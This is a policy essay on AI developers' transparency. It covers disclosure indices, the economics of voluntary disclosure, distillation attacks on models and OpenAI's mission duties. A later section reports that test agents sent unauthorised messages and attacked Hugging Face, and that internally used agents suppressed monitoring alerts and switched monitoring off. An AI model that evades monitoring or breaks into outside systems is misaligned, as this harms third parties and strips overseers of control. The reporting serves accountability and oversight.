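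The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent scoring of AI companies' safety practices. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. For information sharing, they gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D-. Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything) and a specification of how it wants its model to behave. OpenAI published only a specification, Elon Musk's xAI published only some of its system prompts, and the other six published neither.

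These grades measure more than disclosure. The ten indicators for information sharing include a company's stance on safety laws, whether it answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence. A lab that published everything but opposed such laws would lose credit. Reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, so nobody can tell how much of Anthropic's lead comes from what it publishes.

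### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is still the most thorough measure of disclosure alone. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. Researchers from Stanford and other universities published editions in 2023, 2024 and December 2025, and no 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026.

The 2025 edition scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles the consequences. One indicator is whether the company discloses the size of its training data, and another is whether it has a published policy to protect whistleblowers.

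Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on their own flagship models: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. For another six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the researchers compiled reports from public documents and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part, and one company replied that its team was too busy.

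Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, then settled the rest by discussion. Companies could respond to their draft scores with corrections or new disclosures, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26) came next. Mistral scored 18, and Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. The mean fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69, which Stanford's summaries give as either 40 or 41.

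Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, scoring only 15% of the available points. They scored 25% on how much people use their models and for what, 26% on computing, and 29% on the models' impact. They scored much higher (69%) on acceptable-use policies, which customers need and which can help a company in court. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, so readers can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or prior exposure to the answers.

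Four groups of companies scored above the overall mean. Calculated from the published scores, their averages are 68 for companies that sell mainly to businesses, 54 for those that wrote their own reports, 50 for those with open-weights flagship models, and 45 for those that had signed at least part of the European Union's code of practice for AI models. IBM belongs to all four groups. Without it, open-weights developers lead the others by 4 points instead of 15, and the code's signatories lead non-signatories by 4 instead of 11.

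Companies that sell to businesses are still more transparent than others when IBM is excluded from the comparison. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it asks about them before buying. IBM advertises its models partly by appealing to this concern. If Wan and colleagues are right, commercial incentives can make companies more open when customers know what to ask for, so the contrast between mission and profit is too simple.

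### How much transparency really fell

The drop from 58 to 40 overstates the decline. Only nine companies appear in both editions, and their scores fell by five or six points on average, with seven falling and two rising. The rest of the drop comes from changes in the sample, including the addition of four companies that averaged 21.5.

The indicators also changed. Of the 100, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from older ones and only 9 stayed the same. Some became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by vaguely describing what its model does, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The stricter indicators may explain some of the lower scores, although IBM's score still rose by 31 points.

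The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that write their own reports can reveal facts that outsiders would not have found, so refusing probably lowers a company's score. Secretive companies may also be more likely to refuse, and readers cannot separate these effects using the scores.

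Still, some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 after it released its Llama 4 model without a technical report. Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret because the 2024 edition covered an open-weights model and the 2025 edition a closed one, and Mistral no longer wrote its own report. But Mistral chose to move its flagship to a closed model, so the method doesn't explain the whole fall.

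A high score does not guarantee useful information. Google earned a point for explaining that its releases "may start with testing internally" before going to trusted testers and then some users, as most software companies do. A company that lacks a fact can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that has it. Each point counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing a change log as for revealing what its model cost.

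Transparency scores don't guarantee that the information companies disclose is true. The scorers judged whether a statement was specific enough but could not check it against a company's internal records. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the same weakness in its own grades, and its evidence includes an outdated public statement by xAI. In May 2025, the company was still describing itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to a PBC, although it had already given up that status. The change had not yet been reported in the news.

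### Scores and legal form

If mission duties made labs more transparent, companies with these duties should score higher. The table lists the legal form of some of the best-known companies and their scores in the two general assessments.

| Legal form | Company | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled by a nonprofit | OpenAI | 35 | B- |
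| PBC with a mission trust | Anthropic | 46 | B+ |
| Ordinary company | IBM | 95 | Not graded |
| Ordinary company | Google | 41 | B- |
| Ordinary company | Meta | 31 | D+ |
| Ordinary company | Mistral | 18 | D- |
| Ordinary company | xAI | 14 | D |

In the 2025 index, OpenAI and Anthropic average 40.5 and the eleven other companies average 40.7. Without IBM, the others average 35.3, about five points below the two mission-bound labs. Because removing one company changes which group scores higher, these averages can't support a conclusion about legal form.

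Each mission-bound category contains only one or two companies, so the effect of legal form can't be separated from the companies' other differences. OpenAI has a huge consumer business, while Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage-based charges, mainly to programmers and companies. That difference in customers could explain why Anthropic scored higher. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which might explain why the two received the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. IBM is far older than either and sells to businesses that want reassurance.

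Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. OpenAI scored 48 in 2023, 49 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. A nonprofit controlled it throughout, so its legal form cannot explain the drop, but the new indicators might explain part of it. Nonprofit control evidently did not stop OpenAI from withholding facts it had once disclosed, though it might have withheld more without that control.

The index excludes nonprofits and universities, on the grounds that their practices naturally differ from those of companies, so it lacks the comparison most relevant to the claim. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of models for use in government, includes one such developer. It scored 39 models on 21 questions about documentation that draw on EU law. The maximum score was 42 points, and the mean was 26.9. Apertus 70B, which a public consortium in Switzerland designed with that law in mind, came first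 with 38.

The consortium's smaller model, Apertus 8B, scored 32, six points below its larger model and only one point above open-weights models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This makes the larger model's score weaker evidence that noncommercial development leads to more transparency, although the consortium did release its data and training code along with the weights.

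## Would stronger mission duties make labs more open about training?

Neither charity law nor the transparency scores give much support to the idea that a mission makes a lab more open about how it trains its models. The idea could still be right if a stronger duty changed what directors want to publish. Laid out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. Publishing training data, methods and computing power costs a lab part of its lead over rivals.
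2. Directors who must serve the public care less about that loss than directors who serve stockholders, and more about what the public gains.
3. So the stronger the duty, the more a lab will publish.

The effect of a stronger duty to benefit the public depends largely on what counts as a benefit. Directors who believe that published training methods would help someone build a dangerous system will see that duty as a reason for secrecy.

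### Why people trust nonprofits

The argument that nonprofits will behave better usually starts with Henry Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Hansmann, a legal scholar and economist, argued that nonprofits exist in markets ordinary firms could serve because of "contract failure", which occurs when the people who pay cannot tell whether they got what they paid for. Someone who gives money for famine relief abroad, for example, can't see whether the food arrives. An owner who could keep the unspent money would be tempted to send less food. The managers of a nonprofit are not allowed to distribute profit, so they gain less by cheating.

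Valentinov (2006), in *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint*, gives the ban on distributing profit a more positive role. By removing the profit motive, the ban lets an organisation adopt a mission to pursue aims that people hold for reasons other than money.

AI training looks like a good case of contract failure, since chatbot users cannot see which books a lab copied or how much electricity it used. In Hansmann's theory, people rely on a nonprofit when they cannot check its work, so trust takes the place of information. A lab that the public trusts because of its legal form may therefore feel less pressure to publish anything.

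Other scholars doubt that the theory applies this broadly. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, limits contract failure to donors and argues that the concept confuses the analysis of nonprofits that serve customers. OpenAI now gets its money from customers and investors, so the theory fits the company less well than it did in 2015. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than firms, and calls it a mistake to compare how much their managers would gain by cheating. That seems right, because a manager who gains little from cheating may also risk little, for instance because no owner is watching.

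Another, simpler problem is that the ban on distributing profit binds the OpenAI Foundation but not OpenAI Group PBC, whose staff write the technical reports. Many of them own shares in the company.

### What buyers infer from silence

In a separate line of economic theory, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that nearly all sellers disclose what they know if disclosure is free and buyers know that the sellers have the information. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate this with students' grades, spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will assume that the silent ones average 2.9. Students above 2.9 then prefer to reveal theirs too, which lowers the silent group's average to 2.45. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain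 from disclosing.

Buyers can reasonably have the same suspicion about a seller. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a chart on which one model has lower lifetime costs. A careful buyer will wonder what was on the charts the salesman didn't bring.

Unravelling can stop early if disclosure costs the firm money. Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) added such a cost to the theory. For an AI lab, it would come mostly from what rivals learn. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* calls information proprietary if revealing it lowers the present value of the firm's cash flows. A good training recipe surely fits that definition.

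Suppose that labs differ in quality, spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each lab knows its own quality. Buyers pay a lab whatever they think its quality is. A lab can prove its quality by publishing its training records, at a cost of c. Buyers assume that a silent lab has the average quality of all silent labs. If every lab below some cutoff T stays silent, that average is T/2. A lab exactly at the cutoff must do equally well either way, so

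T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

When publishing costs a lab 30 (c = 30), only labs with quality above 60, the top 40%, publish. A lab at exactly 60 earns 30 either way, because buyers pay it 60 if it publishes, less the cost of 30, and pay silent labs 30. If the cost reaches 50, no labs publish.

If the directors have a mission and value publication for its own sake at 10 on the same scale, their net cost is 20 and the cutoff falls to 40. If they instead think publication creates a hazard worth 10, their net cost is 40 and the cutoff rises to 80.

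| What directors think of publishing | Net cost | Cutoff | Share of labs that publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only costs money | 30 | 60 | 40% |
| The public gains 10 | 20 | 40 | 60% |
| It creates a hazard of 10 | 40 | 80 | 20% |
| It creates a hazard of 20 or more | 50 or more | None | 0% |

A change of 10 in the value directors place on openness moves the cutoff for publishing by 20. When more labs publish, the remaining silent ones are worse on average, so buyers pay them less, which leads still more labs to publish. If the theory is roughly right, even a weak preference for openness, or a weak fear of it, could have quite a large effect.

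The arithmetic also shows that caring less about money differs from caring more about the public, though the argument for mission duties treats them as the same. Directors who count every dollar at half its value equally discount the cost of publishing and the higher price that publishing earns, so their cutoff stays at 60. Caring less about money makes a lab more open only if its directors also think openness does some good. If they value openness at 10 and count money at half its value, the cutoff drops to 20.

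The cutoff also depends on what buyers believe. The cutoff of 40 assumes that buyers treat silent mission-driven labs as a separate group with an average quality of 20. If buyers lumped a single mission-driven lab together with ordinary companies, its cutoff would be 50. If buyers trusted the mission enough to credit a silent lab with a quality of 40 instead of 20, the cutoff would return to 60, the same as without a mission. In that case, the trust Hansmann describes would cancel the whole effect of the duty.

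### Where AI labs differ from the textbook

It is unrealistic to assume that every lab loses the same amount by publishing its training methods. Smith's slides distinguish good news that discourages competitors from good news that helps them. A training method that works helps competitors once it is published, so the best labs have the most to lose by publishing theirs.

Suppose publication costs 10 for labs below 80 and 80 for labs above, because only the best labs have something worth copying. The best labs then stay silent, so weak labs can stay silent too without revealing that they are weak. Only labs between about 54 and 80 publish. Smith mentions a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer with a similar outcome, in which firms disclose only moderate values. This describes the AI industry reasonably well, since the fullest accounts of training tend to come from capable developers some way behind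 the leaders.

Another difference is that buyers can test a language model directly. They can find out whether it writes good code without a list of its training data, so they can infer little about its quality from a lab's silence about the data. They can't check for themselves whether the lab obtained the data lawfully or how much energy the training took. Silence should therefore put off only the customers who care about such things.

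A lab may not have the information at all. One that rents its chips, for example, might not know how much electricity its training run used. In a 1985 paper, Ronald Dye showed that this possibility also stops unravelling, because buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller is hiding something or doesn't know it.

Evidence from other markets suggests that voluntary disclosure is patchy. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a paper on information gaps in AI markets, notes that makers of healthier foods tend to label them voluntarily, while makers of less healthy ones often don't. It adds that labs can choose what to include in the documents they publish with their models. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that small costs need not prevent full disclosure when firms can publicly choose how much cost to bear. Whether labs disclose fully may therefore depend on how much they would lose by doing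 so.

### What rivals learn without being told

Rivals want what the leading labs know, and they can get some of it through distillation, without the labs disclosing anything. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects its answers and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

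In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the same accusation against six Chinese companies. They said the companies had taken billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies believe this considerably shortened the companies' development and lowered their training costs. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired this way.

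The American labs making these accusations have their own interests, since they compete with the Chinese companies they accuse. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that the two governments are also in a dispute over AI, in which China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States restricts Chinese models. But Anthropic's conduct suggests that it takes the threat of distillation seriously. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic and described the lost revenue as meaningful.

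The same article gives a rare measurement of how much hiding a model's reasoning hinders copying. Anthropic trained copies of its Claude Opus 4.8 model and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. A copy trained on the model's full written reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems, and one trained only on summaries of that reasoning solved 71.8%. Hiding the full text therefore lowered the copy's score by 8.6 percentage points, which is a real loss, but a competitor could still build a useful product from the summaries.

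Labs have made it much harder to copy their models through distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a reduction of around 90 to 99% in harvested data. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, such attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

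All this supports the premise that information about a frontier model is valuable to competitors. It is weaker evidence that publishing facts about *training* would hurt a lab commercially, because the copying happened while the labs were keeping those facts secret. If rivals can extract a model's abilities from its answers, keeping the training methods secret protects a lab less than it seems to. The new defences may reverse this, because once rivals can no longer copy a model from its answers, published methods become relatively more useful to them and publishing does the lab more harm.

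Some disclosures would also help competitors much more than others. A detailed account of how a lab selects and filters data, or designs practice tasks, could save a rival months of experiments, but an energy bill could not. Yet labs withhold both. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours. Wan and colleagues found that in 2025 it no longer disclosed its training compute, energy use or carbon emissions. The energy figures would probably have been of little use to a competitor, so lack of interest or effort may explain their absence better than competition does.

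Disclosing training data also risks lawsuits, because a list of sources shows copyright owners whom to sue. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. This risk does not fade as a model becomes obsolete. A nonprofit faces it too, and its directors would have to pay damages out of money meant for its purpose.

The best argument for the mission premise comes from a remark in Smith's slides. A firm loses when it leaks useful information to rivals, but society may not, because someone else benefits. Unlike a profit-seeking board, which counts only the firm's loss, a board that serves humanity should also count the rival's gain, and might conclude that publishing does almost no net harm.

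Anthropic replies that rivals' gains can be harmful. It says that companies release distilled models with weaker safeguards than the originals, which could help people misuse biology or carry out cyberattacks. If so, a board that serves humanity should be *more* secretive than one that cares only about its own sales. The disagreement over openness is largely about whether rivals' gains cause such harm, an empirical question that a stronger legal duty would not settle.

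### How OpenAI read its own mission

OpenAI's leaders leaned towards sharing less of their science even when they had no investors to please. Soon after they promised to encourage publication, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in an email of 2 January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as the organisation got closer to building AI, according to TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Elon Musk, then the best-known donor, agreed, answering "Yup".

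Sutskever was responding to an article that warned that publishing everything could help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware build an unsafe AI. So he had a mission-based reason for secrecy within weeks of the founding, when OpenAI was purely a nonprofit. The email also gives a more practical reason for openness. As quoted in VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*, Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Many researchers want to publish, and a new lab could offer them that freedom even if it couldn't match Google's salaries.

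The emails are a selective sample, because OpenAI (2024) published them to defend itself after Musk sued and would have had little reason to include messages that showed a firmer commitment to openness. They do show that at least two founders saw no conflict between the mission and secrecy. Investors are unlikely to have forced this view on them, since the first investors with a claim on profits arrived three years later.

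By March 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a company with investors and a very popular product. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, as well as how the company assembled the data. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons.

The document is informative in some ways. OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller training runs, some with only a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But the accompanying graph shows computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can check the accuracy of the prediction but can't learn how much computing OpenAI used. OpenAI also admitted that it had accidentally included part of a well-known test in the training data. It described the model's risks at length and was far more forthcoming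 about them than about training.

In a 2023 interview with The Verge, quoted on downes.ca, Sutskever said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding training details, though he expected that to change. In another part of the interview, quoted in timboucher.ca's *Incoming hot take on this Verge article*, he said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong", and predicted that everyone would soon see that open-sourcing powerful AI was unwise. His remarks suggest that competition was the main reason in 2023 and that he sincerely expected safety to become the main reason later.

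This is fairly strong evidence that nonprofit control is not enough to make a lab open. It is weaker evidence about what a stronger duty would do, because nobody outside the lab knows whether the nonprofit's board ever considered the question. The staff may have decided for themselves.

OpenAI could not so easily repeat its two reasons for withholding training methods today, the hazard of publishing them and the lost sales. If the board treats publication as a safety and security decision, the 2025 agreements forbid it from considering stockholders' financial interests, so it could cite only the hazard. In practice the restriction may change little, because directors could say that the mission itself requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful competitors. If the board instead treats publication as an ordinary business decision, it may weigh the lost sales openly.

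Outsiders can still try to tell the two motives apart. A lab that worries mainly about hazards should be willing to reveal harmless facts, such as who licensed data to it and how much energy it used, and to show the dangerous details to trusted experts in private. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to third parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. If OpenAI followed through, it acted as one would expect of a lab with a real dilemma.

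### The developers that publish almost everything

Some developers publish their training data and code. Ai2, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025 with every stage of training, along with the data and code. Ai2's *Olmo 3* calls this the entire model flow. People can trace the model back to the data it learned from. On 30 November 2026, the institute added five small models called Olmicro and published their data, code and test results. According to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), it also published 1,707 saved copies from different points in training, which researchers can use to study how a model learns.

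The Swiss consortium behind Apertus, which is similarly open, consists of two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre.

None of these models is close to the frontier. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest of the five models has 2.7 billion parameters, its adjustable numbers. oaoage reports that after additional training, this model solved 77.3% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. DeepSeek's R1 had scored 97.3% by January 2025, so on this one test Olmicro is at least 22 months behind. The comparison is a little unfair, since Ai2 designed Olmicro for research on modest computers. But even Olmo 3 has no more than 32 billion parameters.

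Computing power gives a rough measure of the gap between Apertus, Switzerland's public model, and leading commercial models. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Apertus, released in 2025, therefore used roughly a third of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023.

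IBM complicates the argument that nonprofit status makes labs more open, because it is an ordinary listed company that earned the highest score in the index's history. Wan and colleagues found that it disclosed six kinds of information that no other company did. IBM's score was for Granite 3.3 (Stanford CRFM, 2025), whose largest version has 8 billion parameters. Like Ai2 and the Swiss universities, IBM is therefore well behind the frontier.

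Their distance from the frontier probably explains part of their openness. A developer has less to fear from imitators if its methods aren't the best available, as in the example where only the middling labs publish. Openness may also keep these developers behind, if it makes it hard to attract the investment that a frontier model needs. Either way, they don't show that a frontier lab could publish as much and stay at the frontier. But being behind is clearly not enough to make a company open, or Meta and Mistral would have scored much better.

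Funding is another part of the explanation, because Ai2 and the Swiss universities do not have to recover their training costs by selling the model. Ai2 began with the fortune of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and in 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to it to build fully open models for science. If Ai2 stopped publishing, it would break its promise to its funders. IBM earns most of its income from software, consulting and hardware, so it too can disclose a good deal about a model without risking much income. Google could do the same for similar reasons, but its score was only average, so a lab that does not depend on model sales can be open but may not want to be.

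IBM's motive probably comes from its business customers, who share a model's risks and so tend to penalize companies that disclose little. But customers don't fully explain IBM's score, since Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored less than half as high. Wan and colleagues conclude that differences between companies mostly reflect how much each prioritizes transparency, more than industry-wide pressure. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why IBM's managers chose this priority and Amazon's did not.

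Legal form matters least in these comparisons. OpenAI kept its methods secret under nonprofit control, and IBM published a great deal without it. Ai2 differs from OpenAI in the content of its purpose. Ai2 describes its mission as building "AI research artifacts anyone can study and extend", which it could not do while keeping its data and code private. OpenAI's purpose is that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and a director can honestly believe that secrecy serves that purpose.

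Strengthening a mission duty like OpenAI's would force directors to take their own view of humanity's interests more seriously, which might lead them to publish less. A duty that explicitly covers training data would be more useful to people who want to know what went into a model. The European Union has taken this approach and requires both companies and nonprofits to publish a summary of their training data.

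## Would stronger mission duties make labs more open about risk?

If a mission duty makes labs more open about anything, it should be risk. Directors with a mission have a legitimate reason to hide training methods, since a careless imitator might use them, but they have much less reason to hide accidents. A rival gains little from learning that a lab's test went wrong. Disclosure mostly hurts the company rather than humanity, through lost reputation and customers and perhaps a lawsuit. The lab can leave out details that would help attackers, such as a flaw it has not yet repaired.

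OpenAI provides the best test. Since October 2025, its directors have had to consider only the mission when making decisions about safety and security. Nine months after this rule took effect, the company had a serious accident.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test of the models' hacking skills. The models were running as hundreds of agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. Hugging Face announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI said anything publicly. The September 2026 update from Not For Private Gain (2026) reconstructs who knew what about the attack.

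| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | A team notices agents exchanging messages they should not have been able to send, but does not grasp what this means | OpenAI staff |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the test and advise that stopping it "was not required" | OpenAI staff |
| 4–7 July | Agents crash an internal server; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing | OpenAI staff |
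| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it | The public |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | The public |
| Early August | OpenAI researchers reveal that the agents' messages began on 12 May | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two outside groups publish their own investigation | The public |

Seventy days passed between the first unauthorised messages and OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If so, not all of the delay was concealment, and no disclosure rule could have made OpenAI report the attack before then. OpenAI has acknowledged that its programs for monitoring models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". But its staff knew about the warning signs in May and June, and a duty to report near misses could have covered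 those. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether those signs were reported to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

After 21 July OpenAI was fairly open. Much of what critics now cite against it comes from its own technical report and from researchers it allowed to speak. The outside investigation, by the nonprofit evaluators METR and Redwood Research, appeared on the same day as the company's report.

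Other labs had smaller accidents of the same kind. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta had also got into other organisations' systems during tests, after configuration mistakes that it attributes to an outside vendor. Anthropic, which has a public purpose in its charter, published its own investigation of three such incidents on 30 July. Meta, an ordinary company, apparently did not report on itself, and the press made its case public a few days later. The mission claim would predict this difference, but this is only one pair of cases. Anthropic also published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, when every lab had reason to search its records and publish before a journalist did.

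### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran dangerous tests under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that it did not. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of them.

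The gap may look worse than it is. These are one side's allegations, and the number of incidents depends heavily on what counts as one. An agent briefly opening a forbidden website is far less serious than an attack on another company, and OpenAI may have published the serious cases and left out the trivial ones. But the complaint says the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents, so the state cannot check this either.

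OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the misbehaviour (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He cited the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

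The complaint describes the cooperation differently, alleging that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This matters for the mission claim because Bonta negotiated the terms of OpenAI's restructuring, which require the company's leaders to meet his office regularly. If his account is accurate, he still needed subpoenas after any meetings that took place, and he learned little more from the subpoenas.

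The suit's title cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance statute, not charity law. Bonta could also use both against companies without a charitable mission, such as Meta. He is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the competition law. The restructuring may still have made him watch OpenAI more closely.

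Official attention seems to have drawn out more information. According to the critics' scorecard *OpenAI Report Card*, California announced its investigation in early September, and about two weeks later OpenAI disclosed several further incidents and a process for reporting future ones. In early October, Boone reports, the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. OpenAI may have planned these disclosures before any official asked, but a company that expects a subpoena has a reason to publish first.

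### The report OpenAI owes the public

The 2025 agreements require OpenAI to publish a yearly progress report, a form of disclosure that exists only because of the company's mission. The attorneys general can enforce this requirement, but the agreements leave the report's content largely to OpenAI.

Not For Private Gain found in early September that no such report had appeared, and there was still no sign of one by early December. The first anniversary of the agreements passed in late October, so the report is probably late, unless OpenAI and the attorneys general count the year from a different date.

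The coalition had asked OpenAI to cover eight topics. Other channels had already brought out parts of some answers.

| Topic requested | What was public by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which decisions count as "safety and security" | Nothing; the contract that defines the SSC's rights is unpublished |
| When and how the SSC has used its powers | It formally asked for two delays, without dates or reasons |
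| The SSC's staff and budget | No sign of any staff dedicated to oversight |
| How the SSC learned of safety incidents | Only that it would oversee the Hugging Face investigation |
| How directors on both boards handle conflicts | No cases; a second director now serves the Foundation alone |
| Plans for helping a safer rival that is close to AGI | The promise is still on OpenAI's website, without a plan |
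| Whether a stock market listing would weaken the Foundation's control | Nothing |
| Which directors count as independent, and by what standard | Neither the names nor the standard |

The two delays became public when the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, testified about them in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. The public learned more about the committee from his testimony than it had from OpenAI in the seven months since the restructuring. The second Foundation-only director is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed on 9 September. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards.

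Not For Private Gain also assessed 20 of the restructuring commitments individually, and its verdicts show how little outsiders can check. It judged OpenAI compliant on 5 and "presumed compliant" on another 8, which mostly means that nobody had seen evidence either way. Those 8 include the regular meetings with officials and the SSC's right to approve the company's safety decisions. The coalition judged OpenAI potentially noncompliant on 3, including the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, and rated the remaining 4 partly met or undecided.

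The Foundation's tax return has been more reliable. Outsiders learned from the return for 2024 that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission, a change it had not announced. Fortune (2026) reports that Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, noticed it first. The return became public in November 2025, nearly eleven months after the end of the year it covers. That is far too slow for an incident like the one in July, but the Foundation has to state its mission every year, even if the wording reflects badly on it. A mission report with fixed questions would probably be more useful than one that lets the company choose its own evidence of progress.

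### Disclosure laws for every large developer

California, New York and the European Union each have laws that require AI developers to answer fixed questions of this kind. Whether these laws apply depends on how capable, widely used or lucrative a developer's models are, not on whether the developer has a mission.

| Law | In force | For the public | For officials only | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
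| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model with a summary of its risk assessments | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | A safety framework | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
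| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 | A summary of training data | Serious incidents and detailed safety documents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

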